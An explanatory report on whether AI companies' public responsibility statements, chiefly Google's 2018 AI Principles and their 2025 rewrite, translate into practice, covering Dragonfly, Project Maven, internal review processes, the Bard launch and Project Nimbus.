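# Corporate statements of responsibility in AI development and whether they translate into safety practice

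## What did Sundar Pichai say about responsibility in 2018, and how can such statements be tested?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have made public statements about their own responsibility since at least 2018. A responsibility statement is a public statement by a company or its leaders about how the company ought to develop or use AI. It may be general, such as a chief executive saying that AI needs care. A responsibility statement is also a voluntary commitment if it promises specific conduct that no law required at the time, such as sending every new model to an outside laboratory for testing.

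People disagree about whether such statements change what companies do. Companies present them as rules that guide research and sales, while sceptics see them as publicity or a way to discourage legislators from intervening. Google is a useful place to start because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke about responsibility repeatedly in 2018 and published written rules in the middle of that year. He has continued to speak about it since, so eight years of his statements can be compared with what Google has done.

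### The statements of 2018

Pichai's first widely reported remark of 2018 came on 19 January, at a town hall in San Francisco hosted by the broadcaster MSNBC and the technology site Recode. Morris (2018), in *Google CEO Has No Regrets About Firing Author of Anti-Diversity Memo*, focused on what Pichai said about a dismissed employee, but Pichai and others kept repeating his remark about AI. He told the moderator, Kara Swisher, that AI was "more profound than, I dunno, electricity or fire" (Gizmodo, 2018). According to Android Authority's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire* (2018), he meant that AI is useful and calls for caution. Android Authority's commentary *Pichai says AI is like fire, but will we get burnt?* (2018) quoted him as adding that "we have to overcome its downsides too", and criticised him for passing over the people who build AI systems, whose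 biases shape what they build.

In Davos five days later, Pichai repeated the comparison, called for international cooperation on the scale of the Paris climate agreement and said that "countries need to demilitarize AI", according to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018). None of this bound Google to anything, and he addressed his one concrete demand, demilitarization, to governments.

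Google's own military work became public soon afterwards. Project Maven was a contract with the US Department of Defense for AI to automatically tag cars, buildings and other objects in drone footage. In April, more than 3,000 Google employees, including senior figures, signed an open letter against it, AI Business (2018) reported. They wrote that the plan would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* reported that the letter eventually had more than 4,000 signatures. Dozens of workers resigned in May, according to Kelleher's (2018) *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Pichai promised to clarify the company's policy.

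On 7 June 2018, Google published a blog post by Pichai setting out the rules now known as the AI Principles. "These are not theoretical concepts; they are concrete standards," he wrote, that would govern research and product development and affect business decisions. The seven objectives were social benefit, the avoidance of unfair bias, building and testing for safety, accountability to people, privacy in design, scientific excellence, and making the technology available for uses that accord with the principles. Under the last objective, Google listed four factors it would weigh in judging a use: its likely purpose, how unusual the technology is, the scale of the effect, and whether Google is supplying a general tool or a custom one.

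Pichai then named four kinds of application that Google would "not design or deploy":

- technologies that cause, or are likely to cause, overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

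Pichai's list of exclusions left much open. He wrote that Google would keep working with governments and the military in fields such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. 9to5Google (2018) reported that Google "will never develop weapons", but Pichai's own statement was weaker and in the present tense: "we are not developing AI for use in weapons". Kelleher pointed out on the day of publication that readers could not tell which weapons have injury as their "principal purpose", or which international norms Google had in mind. A PDF edition of Google's *AI Principles* also states that the list "may evolve", a line missing from the blog post. In February 2025, Google rewrote the principles and dropped the exclusions for weapons and surveillance.

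Critics had tried to hold the company to the fourth exclusion long before then. In August 2018, two months after the principles appeared, The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a secret plan for a censored search engine in China that would block broad categories of information about democracy, human rights and peaceful protest. Members of Congress raised it on 11 December, when Pichai testified before the House Judiciary Committee. *Written Testimony of Sundar Pichai, Chief Executive Officer, Google LLC* (Pichai, 2018) was his prepared statement for the hearing, which was about how Google collects, uses and filters data. Much of the questioning concerned political bias in search results, but Representative David Cicilline told Pichai that Dragonfly seemed "completely inconsistent" with the AI Principles (The Intercept, 2018).

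Pichai answered that Dragonfly was an internal effort. "Right now there are no plans to launch search in China," he said, as UPI (2018) quoted him, and he promised to be transparent if that changed. Abril (2018) noted in *Lawmakers Grill Google CEO Sundar Pichai. But He Emerges Merely Singed* that the denial covered only "current" plans. Pichai declined a questioner's request to rule out a tool for surveillance and censorship in China, saying it was ideal "to explore possibilities". He also conceded that more than 100 people had worked on Dragonfly at one point. The Intercept's sources put the number closer to 300, and the site had a leaked transcript in which Google's head of search, Ben Gomes, discussed a launch between January and April 2019.

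That same afternoon Pichai gave the Washington Post an interview, which NDTV republished. He called fears about harmful uses of AI "very legitimate" and said that the technology industry has to realise it "just can't build it, and then fix it". He said that regulating a technology in its early days is hard, "but I do think companies should ...", a conclusion many critics of the industry would not share. He offered the AI Principles as an example, while granting that Google might not have got everything right, and likened the effort to the early years of genetics, when biologists set limits on their own research. Asked whether a Chinese product might let officials see who had searched for sensitive terms, he said, "It's a hypothetical." That answer is hard to reconcile with his statement about building and fixing. If a company cannot build first and fix later, Google should have answered the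 surveillance question before a hundred people had worked on the product. Google could reply that it was exploring the product, not launching it. The principles don't specify at what stage of a project they begin to apply, though their wording, "design or deploy", seems to cover the early stages too.

### Pichai's position since 2018

By January 2020 Pichai was asking for regulation. He wrote in the Financial Times that companies could not simply build new technology and "let market forces decide" its use, and that AI was too important to leave unregulated. According to Input, the article might be sincere or might be a "preemptive strike" that would let Google argue later that it had tried to do the right thing. Pichai also repeated his comparison of AI with fire, at Davos that month (TechCentral, *AI will be more profound than fire or electricity*, 2020) and on CBS in April 2023, when he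 said AI would one day be "far more capable than anything we've ever seen before" (Fortune, 2023).

A few weeks before that broadcast, Pichai had faced a request to act on such views. In March 2023 an open letter, signed by the Tesla chief executive Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among others, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* (Mollman, 2023) reported Pichai's reply on the podcast Hard Fork. Asked whether AI could destroy humanity, he said this was within the range of possibilities, but he would not commit Google to a pause. When the interviewers asked why he could not simply email his engineers, he said, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He thought no pause could work without governments. The argument has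 some force, since a company that stops alone gives up its position and may leave the overall risk much as it was. It also means that, at least on this point, Google's restraint depended on whether others showed restraint too.

On 29 September 2026, Pichai and other executives signed a White House accord on internal risk reviews, outside evaluators and reviews by company boards. Pichai said the companies were adopting processes similar to corporate financial controls. The accord, another voluntary document, creates no legally enforceable standards and no regulator, according to Prokerala's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding" and "all self-regulating". Pichai had recommended roughly this arrangement in December 2018.

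In October 2026, Pichai described how Google had handled Gemini 4 Argon, then its newest frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time). "We made sure we tested it safely and deployed it carefully," he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, adding that Google "took a bit longer than our other models, given its capabilities". He acknowledged that work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, had "clear gaps", so Google also monitored its models in real time so it could step in when one behaved unexpectedly. He wanted shared industry standards and independent evaluators next, similar to accounting standards and auditors. He said regulation "will end up playing a role".

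Other Google leaders took a similar position that month. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* that James Manyika, a senior vice-president, said AI capabilities should not advance faster than the management of risk. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, wanted rules of the "right size" but did not specify them when the interviewer pressed her, as NDTV noted in *AI Is Too Important Not To Regulate, Says Google DeepMind's Top Voice*. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, had been more specific in July, when he proposed that a US-led standards body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, test frontier AI systems. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body by September.

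Pichai has moved from favoring self-regulation towards favoring law since 2018, though less than it may seem. In 2018 he said that early regulation was hard, but he never said it was wrong. In his later statements he asks for regulation in general, but does not promise that Google will give up anything it wants if no regulation is passed.

### Five kinds of statement

These statements differ widely in what would count as breaking them. In the simplest kind, the company states what it cares about without naming any act. According to Kapila, in *'Impressive work by Google'*, Pichai announced record first-day use of a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, in November 2026 and thanked teams who were working to ensure that Google kept advancing AI responsibly. Only an admission by the company could show that statement to be false. The same is true of the objective of being "socially beneficial".

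A prohibition names something the company will not do, so one clear counterexample shows that the company has broken it. The 2018 exclusion of weapons is a prohibition, but its definition of a weapon leaves room for dispute. A system that picks out objects in drone footage helps soldiers find targets, yet its maker can still say that its principal purpose is to analyse images.

The first exclusion, on overall harm, is conditional. Where there is a material risk of harm, Google wrote, "we will proceed only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". If a product did serious damage, a critic alleging a breach would have to show that Google did not believe this on the day of the launch, and the damage is no evidence about that belief. Measuring the benefits and harms would not settle the matter either, because Google gave no unit for comparing, say, earlier cancer diagnoses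 with wrongful arrests, and no figure for "substantially". It did not state whose benefit may offset whose harm, so a small gain to many millions of users could in principle outweigh a grave injury to a few. It named nobody to make the judgement and promised no record of it. Under the first objective, Google makes nearly the same commitment, to proceed if the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides", so it is unclear what the exclusion adds. A hypothetical promise not to sell face recognition to police forces until an outside laboratory had published the system's error rates might be a worse policy, but anyone could tell whether Google had kept it.

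Companies also promise procedures. Google's third objective says "we will test AI technologies in constrained environments and monitor their operation after deployment", though only "in appropriate cases". The White House accord consists of procedures. A common one is red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Another is publishing a model card (some companies call it a system card), in which the developer reports the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It is comparatively easy to check whether a company followed a procedure, but this reveals little about the outcome. A company can hold a review, get bad results and still release the model as planned, with no change to the timing, the recipients or the safeguards.

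Conditional promises, of the form "if the model can do X, we will do Y", are meant to close that gap. They make up much of companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies for finding and limiting severe risks from their models. The main examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. X is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as limits on access, filters, monitoring or protection against theft. If Y is to stop training or releasing the model until the safeguards are in place, the promise is a pause commitment. Google's 2018 text contains no step that follows automatically from a measured ability.

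The form of a promise does not by itself make it testable, as two announcements from November 2026 show. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not specify the initial limit, so there is not yet one to test against. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. The initial delay can be checked against a stated length and date, but any extension depends on the company's own satisfaction. Amodei also wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely,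 and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Like Google's "we believe", that condition is hard to test because it depends on what the company believes.

The last kind is the legal duty, which binds a company even if its leaders no longer agree with it, and which someone outside the company can enforce. Amodei asked for such duties in the same essay, including mandatory risk assessments and independent audits: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Two days later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that his first such appeal, in September, and the White House accord had led to "no new laws, no real enforcement". A statute can be as vague as a blog post, but a court or an agency, rather than the company,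 decides what it means.

### Three tests

A statement of any of these kinds raises the question of whether the company did what it said. For a value, there may be no answer. Testing the other kinds requires a dated promise, a definite interpretation of it, and a record of what the company did in practice, not further documents. A company can adopt a policy on paper while its practice continues unchanged, which is called decoupling. Dragonfly shows how a dispute over compliance can stall because people interpret the promise differently. Cicilline thought that a censored search engine plainly contravened human rights, but Google had excluded only technologies whose *purpose* contravenes them, and Pichai described the purpose as "providing users with information".

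Even when a company acts as it promised, the promise may not be the reason. Google announced that it would not renew its Project Maven military contract before Pichai published the principles, which included a rule against weapons, so the principles cannot have caused that decision. The more likely cause of both is the protest by thousands of employees. The principles may still have caused later refusals. Showing that would require a record from the time of the decision in which someone cites the rule, or a case in which following it cost the company money that a competitor without the rule went on to earn. The role of Google's safety framework in the extra time taken with Argon is similarly hard to establish. Pichai attributed the extra time to the model's capabilities, which is equally consistent with a company following its framework and one that would have been careful with a powerful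 product anyway.

The third test is whether an outsider can verify the statement. The public learned of Dragonfly because employees leaked it, and months later Pichai and The Intercept's sources still gave very different numbers for the staff involved. On Argon, Pichai did not tell Kantrowitz the number of extra days or name a test that the model might have failed. His account may well be accurate, but listeners have only his word for it. A model card helps, though the developer writes it. An external audit goes further, because an independent body with access to non-public information checks the company's claims. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic went some way towards this when it invited METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, to review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice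 as fast as a year earlier, a finding unlikely to make the company look cautious. But Pichai's comparison with financial auditors breaks down here, because METR was there by invitation, whereas the law requires companies listed on the stock market to let their auditors in, whatever they have promised.

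## How did Google's principles affect its product decisions?

In 2018 Google set up an internal process for applying the AI Principles to its research, products and sales. Staff specialists reviewed proposals and suggested changes, and senior executives decided the hardest cases. Google credits this process with several refusals, most notably its decision not to sell general-purpose facial recognition. Executives approved the chatbot Bard in 2023, reportedly after two Google reviewers had tried to stop it.

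### How a review worked

Six months after publishing the principles, Google announced a review structure with three groups. A responsible innovation team handled daily operations and first assessments. Its members included ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, supplied technical and professional knowledge. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases and decisions affecting several products. Google later named the council the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC).

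Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) describes the company's review process. Any employee could request a review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea, and the central team also searched the company's pipeline for risky projects. Reviewers compared the proposal with the principles and with earlier cases, consulted specialists if needed, and worked out changes with the project team. The central team then decided how to proceed. Cases that were too hard or could affect several products went to the executive council, which could order major changes or stop the project. The central team kept a library of past decisions to use as precedents.

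Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* says a team "can request" a review before launch, which suggests that many products could go ahead without one. A review ended in approval, approval with conditions, or non-approval. If a new application might affect more than one product area, the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC) made the final decision.

Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other organisations, used one committee to examine products in development and another, made up of four senior executives, to examine proposals to build custom AI for customers. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) states that all four executives had to agree, so any one of them could block a deal at that level, though the committee could also pass a case upwards. Google gave no such voting rule for the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), which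 it described as a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives.

The people with the most training in ethics and human rights gave advice, while the people who ran products and businesses made the final decisions. One argument for this arrangement is that an executive with authority over a product can change it, whereas engineers may ignore an ethics team that has no such authority. But a reviewer who wanted to stop a launch had to persuade executives who had their own reasons to want it.

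Alphabet's board also had no explicit duty to supervise the AI Principles. In a shareholder proposal published by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024), investors asked Alphabet to make the board's audit and compliance committee responsible, in its charter, for the "comprehensive and complete implementation" of the principles. The charter did not mention AI, although Pichai had called the principles concrete standards six years earlier.

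### Facial recognition and other refusals

By December 2018 Google had conducted more than 100 reviews. It reported that most of the proposals fitted the principles, but that it had held back in "a small number" of cases. It gave the example of a general-purpose facial recognition API (application programming interface), which would have let customers' software use Google's service to match faces against any set of photographs they chose, including photographs of protesters or suspects.

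Google Cloud's reviewers proposed withholding the API, and the executive council agreed. This was a postponement, since Google said it would not offer the API "before working through important technology and policy questions". Google did not specify the questions or say who would decide whether it had answered them.

In the meantime Google built a much narrower product, a Celebrity Recognition API for media companies that wanted to search their film and video archives for famous people. It hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a nonprofit that advises companies, to assess the product's effects on human rights. BSR warned that customers might misuse the tool for surveillance. On its advice, Google limited access to customers it had vetted, defined "celebrity" narrowly, and let celebrities opt out. Customers could not add faces to the list of celebrities, even for private use. The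 ATRC approved the product with these limits.

Google also kept using facial recognition in its own devices. The Nest Hub Max, a smart display for the home, has a feature called Face Match that recognises members of the household. Google left the feature off by default and made the device do the matching itself, so it sends no images to Google after setup. Google's 2018 refusal therefore covered selling a general facial recognition tool to other organisations, not using the technology itself.

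On that narrower reading, Google seems to have done what it said. Whether it did so because of the principles is less certain, though the evidence is better here than for most corporate promises. Customers in several industries had asked for facial recognition, so Google could have made money selling it, and Amazon was selling it to American police forces at the time. Google claimed in 2020 to have been the first major company to decide against selling a general-purpose version. But civil liberties groups were already campaigning against sales to police in 2018, and Google's employees had just forced the company out of Project Maven, so a company with no written principles might have made the same choice that year.

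Outsiders can see what is on sale in Google Cloud's public list of products, but custom contracts and the council's deliberations are private. BSR's assessment is the best evidence from outside the company, but Google commissioned it, and it examined the celebrity tool, not the decision to withhold the general one.

A less famous refusal may be stronger evidence that the principles mattered. In 2019 Google Cloud's product committee considered selling AI to assess people's creditworthiness. According to Google, the committee concluded that a product built with the technology and data of the time could harm people because of their gender or race, and would conflict with the principle against unfair bias. The committee reviewed the idea again in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion. The four executives who reviewed custom deals turned down many credit projects customers proposed, and in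 2020 Google Cloud paused all custom credit work.

In this case, Google names the rule, the committee that applied it and the business the company gave up, but this is Google's own account, written after the event. Reuters provided some confirmation in September 2021 by reporting that Google Cloud had turned away a financial firm that wanted help deciding whom to lend to. That confirmation is only partly independent, because Reuters drew largely on interviews with the companies' own ethics chiefs.

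Reviewers changed or limited other work without stopping it. After several cases involving text-to-speech, which turns writing into a synthetic voice, the executive council decided that Google would not release the models for anyone to download and modify, because they could be misused. In another case, researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, found five ways to fool a detector of deepfakes (realistic fake images or video of a person). Their paper might have helped forgers, but Google let them publish it because it would also help people build better detectors. Google did not release the model they had used.

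The whole system is hard to judge from these cases because Google chose which ones to describe. It later wrote of "thousands" of reviews since 2019, and a phrase like "a small number" of refusals could mean one in twenty or one in a thousand. A low refusal rate could mean that the process approves nearly everything, but a good process may also refuse little because engineers who know the rules don't propose products that break them.

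### The council that lasted nine days

In December 2018, Google said it would add an external advisory group to its internal reviewers. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Kent Walker was in charge of global affairs at Google, including legal and policy work. *Google Brings in Outside AI Advisors* (AIwire, 2019) listed bias in machine learning and the proper use of facial recognition among the subjects the council would consider.

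The council's membership was immediately controversial. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google added a note to Walker's announcement saying it was ending the council because it "can't function as we wanted". Google promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions".

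The outside council Google had promised lasted nine days. It probably would not have stopped many products, because it could only advise Google, not block anything. But it could have given eight people outside the company a regular view of how Google applied its principles. Commissioning BSR to assess one product was a much smaller substitute, since Google chose both the product and the assessor.

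### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

The next dispute concerned critics inside the company. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics research team. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and now run chatbots. They argued that such models absorb prejudice from their training data, use a great deal of energy, and produce fluent text that readers may wrongly trust.

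Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions for staying, and in December 2020 she left. Gebru says Google fired her, but Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI work, wrote that the paper ignored relevant research and had reached internal reviewers too late. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 after she searched company email for evidence about Gebru's treatment. It accused Mitchell of moving confidential files outside the company.

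Google's report for 2021 alludes to the first of these departures without giving a name. "After a prominent researcher left Google", the company revised its review of research papers to make it more consistent and transparent, and appointed human resources specialists to look at sensitive exits. A year earlier its progress report had praised model cards, likening them to nutrition labels for AI, and mentioned the 2019 paper that introduced them. Mitchell was the first author of that paper and Gebru the last. (In 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing the card for it.)

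The dispute was about publishing research, for which Google had a separate procedure, so it provides little direct evidence of how reviewers treated products. Its indirect effect could be more important. Google's process relied on employees to bring forward risky projects and object to them, and after 2021 an employee with doubts about a language model had two well-known examples of people who had raised such doubts and lost their jobs. By Google's account they left for other reasons, but a cautious employee might have stayed quiet without knowing whose account was right.

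### LaMDA and Bard

Google announced its own conversational model, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), in May 2021. The ATRC considered large language models that year and decided, according to Google, that research could "continue cautiously" but that nobody should launch such a model without a full AI Principles review. This made a previously optional review mandatory before launch.

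Google kept LaMDA from the general public for almost two years. By May 2022 thousands of employees had tried it, as *Google Demos New Conversational AI Model and Opens AI Test Kitchen* (2022) reported, and the company was inviting outsiders to apply to test its unfinished AI tools. This programme began in August with limited demonstrations for small groups of Android users in the United States, according to ETCentric's *Google Debuts AI Test Kitchen, LaMDA Language Generator* (2022). In January 2023 Google still spoke of a "differentiated and careful approach" to LaMDA, Inshorts' *Taking careful approach to deploy Waymo, AI chatbot LaMDA* reported.

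There is some evidence for this caution besides Google's own statements. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that two engineers behind LaMDA, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had repeatedly pressed Google to open their chatbot to outsiders. Executives refused, at least once because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The engineers left in 2021 to found their own chatbot company. Their departure was a real loss for Google, and the episode suggests that somebody there was applying standards of the kind the principles describe. Google also had commercial reasons for caution. It earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and a chatbot that invented facts could have damaged a business that depends on people trusting Google's answers.

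OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it quickly attracted millions of users. In January 2023 the New York Times reported that, according to an internal presentation, Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and create a "green lane" for faster reviews. Google announced Bard in February and opened it to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. When it opened access, Google (2023) wrote that Bard ran on "a lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA" and warned users that language models are "not without their faults".

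The New York Times reported the next month that two employees who reviewed AI products had tried to block the launch in March because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The newspaper's sources claimed that Jen Gennai, who had founded and still led the responsible innovation team, changed their assessment to make the risks look smaller. Bloomberg reported the same month that she had overruled her team's finding that Bard was not ready, and that one employee who tested it had called it a "pathological liar".

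Gennai disputed this. She told the New York Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the document and added risks to it. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who judged that a limited experimental launch was appropriate, with extra protections and warnings to users.

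The two sides disagree about whether Gennai weakened the reviewers' assessment, and the document that would settle the question is not public. Both agree that reviewers examined Bard, that at least some of them opposed the launch, and that executives went ahead. Google thus appears to have kept the ATRC's 2021 promise, which required a review but no particular result. The procedure Google published in 2020 also allowed executives to overrule the reviewers. If there was a failure here, it was mostly in the design of the process, which gave the reviewers no veto.

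Google's principles called for AI that was "appropriately cautious". Whether Bard met that standard is debatable, but the principles may well have led Google to limit it with a waiting list, a smaller model and a warning. They don't explain the launch date well, because the principles and the requirement for a full review were the same in March 2023 as they had been the previous autumn. What had changed was that Google's main competitor had released a product that threatened its business. Google most likely launched a chatbot when it did because of competition, while the review affected how it launched. The long delay over LaMDA is therefore less impressive as evidence of caution, since for most of that time no rival product was forcing Google to choose.

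Outsiders could not have checked any of this from what Google published at the launch. They learned of the objections because employees spoke to reporters.

### Who can stop a launch now?

Google has moved its reviewers several times since. In January 2024 it broke up the responsible innovation team. Gennai had left her post that month, and *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that her team had about 30 people, a small number for a company that had carried out thousands of reviews. A spokesman said that 90 percent of the team would move to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, and 10 percent would stay where they were.

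That April, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*, the company moved other specialists in responsible AI from its research division to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". DeepMind had its own review group, the Responsibility and Safety Council. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a page online in March 2026, Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility, co-chaired the council, which evaluated research, projects and collaborations.

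King also co-signed Google's latest account of its practices, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), published in February 2026. It describes how Google applies its AI Principles, in their shorter 2025 version, to research and products. Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development* summarised several layers of oversight throughout a model's life. The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026) noted more testing by simulated attackers, a review before launch and monitoring afterwards. The process now begins earlier and ends later than it did in 2018, but Google still runs it and reports on it itself.

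*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced a change in DeepMind's leadership on 5 August 2026. Demis Hassabis became the laboratory's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, long one of his deputies, took over the laboratory's operations and now reports to Pichai. Google was under commercial strain at the time. The flagship version of its latest Gemini model, planned for June, was months late, according to The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026), and Jeff Dean was leaving with at least three prominent colleagues to start a company.

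Later that month, news emerged that Google was also moving King's team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division responsible for lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September. The team studies the psychological effects of chatbots and tests Gemini models for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are among the risks covered by Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Some staff feared losing independence and access to the people building the models, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported a further worry that the team would become worse at detecting threats.

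Google's reason for moving its AI risk assessment team out of DeepMind was that uniting its safety and responsibility teams would give them more influence over models and products, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). King said the team would continue the same work and keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind. She added that Google would continue to support publication of the team's research.

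The staff's fears are plausible, but the move departs less from past practice than it appears to. The responsible innovation team that reviewed Bard already belonged to global affairs, as does trust and safety. Inside DeepMind, too, one executive was in charge of both policy and some safety work. Stanford University's *Tom Lue*, a profile that was online in May 2026, lists legal affairs, public policy and the governance of frontier AI safety among his responsibilities. There is also a case for putting reviewers outside the laboratory, because the head of a laboratory whose main product is late has an obvious interest in a favourable test result. A lobbying division has different interests, but an unfavourable result may be just as unwelcome there. Google's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the one it gave in 2024, when it moved responsible AI staff into DeepMind so that they would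 be near the models.

The public record does not show who can now stop a launch. Pichai presumably can, as chief executive, and Kavukcuoglu's control of operations probably lets him hold back a DeepMind model. The ATRC once had the final decision on applications that affected several product areas, and the Responsibility and Safety Council evaluated DeepMind's projects. Google has not made clear whether either body can refuse a release under the new arrangement. It is also unclear what happens if King's team finds a model too dangerous and Kavukcuoglu disagrees. In August, King gave assurances about staff, computing and access, but none about a power to refuse a release.

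## What happened to the companies' limits on military and surveillance work?

Google was free to change the rules its reviewers applied, and on 4 February 2025 it deleted the list of applications it would not pursue, which had covered weapons and some kinds of surveillance. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use about a year earlier, and Meta and Anthropic had both made exceptions to theirs during 2024. Anthropic later kept two of its remaining limits in a dispute with the Pentagon, and the US government responded by excluding the company from military contracts.

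### The 2025 rewrite

James Manyika and Demis Hassabis announced Google's new AI Principles in *Responsible AI*, a company blog post that also introduced its annual progress report. The new principles replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) reports that, under the second tenet, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

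The 2018 reference to international law remains, without the qualification about a technology's *purpose* that had stalled the dispute over Dragonfly. But international law permits most weapons, so a company can supply them to a military and still respect the law.

In 2018 Google ruled out weapons, however useful it thought they might be. Manyika and Hassabis promised instead to judge specific work by whether its benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", so Google can now approve a weapon if it thinks the weapon is useful enough.

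They gave several reasons for the change. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. The G7 group of large democracies and the International Organization for Standardization, among others, had published frameworks that companies could follow. They also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should build AI that "supports national security".

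The last reason is less persuasive because the 2018 text did not keep Google out of national security. Pichai had expressly reserved the right to do other work for the military, and in December 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. A defence contract did not in itself break the principles, so a critic had to show that Google was supplying a weapon or surveillance of the prohibited kind.

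It is hard to see why international competition, even if it is a reason to build weapons, would require a company to drop a promise about surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In their post, Manyika and Hassabis did not discuss that promise or mention that Google had removed the exclusions. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the same post. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American nonprofit, accused Google of breaking its promise.

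### Project Nimbus

The longest dispute over the old exclusions concerned Israel. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Israel's finance ministry named the defence establishment among the customers, and a ministry lawyer said the terms prevented the companies from denying service to particular government bodies. Google said the contract was for ordinary ministries using its commercial cloud and was not aimed at classified or military work connected with weapons or intelligence.

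Several publications reported evidence that casts doubt on that description. Time reported in April 2024 that Google had drafted a contract to charge Israel's defence ministry for consulting on its use of Google's cloud. In December 2024 the New York Times reported on internal documents from before the deal, in which Google staff worried that Israel might use the services in connection with human rights violations. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that Google employees had hurried to give Israel's military more access to AI tools after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

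None of this proves that Google broke the 2018 principles. A general cloud service is not a weapon by "principal purpose", and Google had promised to consider, among other factors, whether it was supplying a general tool or a custom one. The surveillance exclusion is more relevant, but outsiders don't know whether Israel used Google's AI for the kind of surveillance it covered. Still, if the finance ministry's lawyer was right about the terms, Google accepted a contract that left it little power to stop uses it had publicly promised to avoid.

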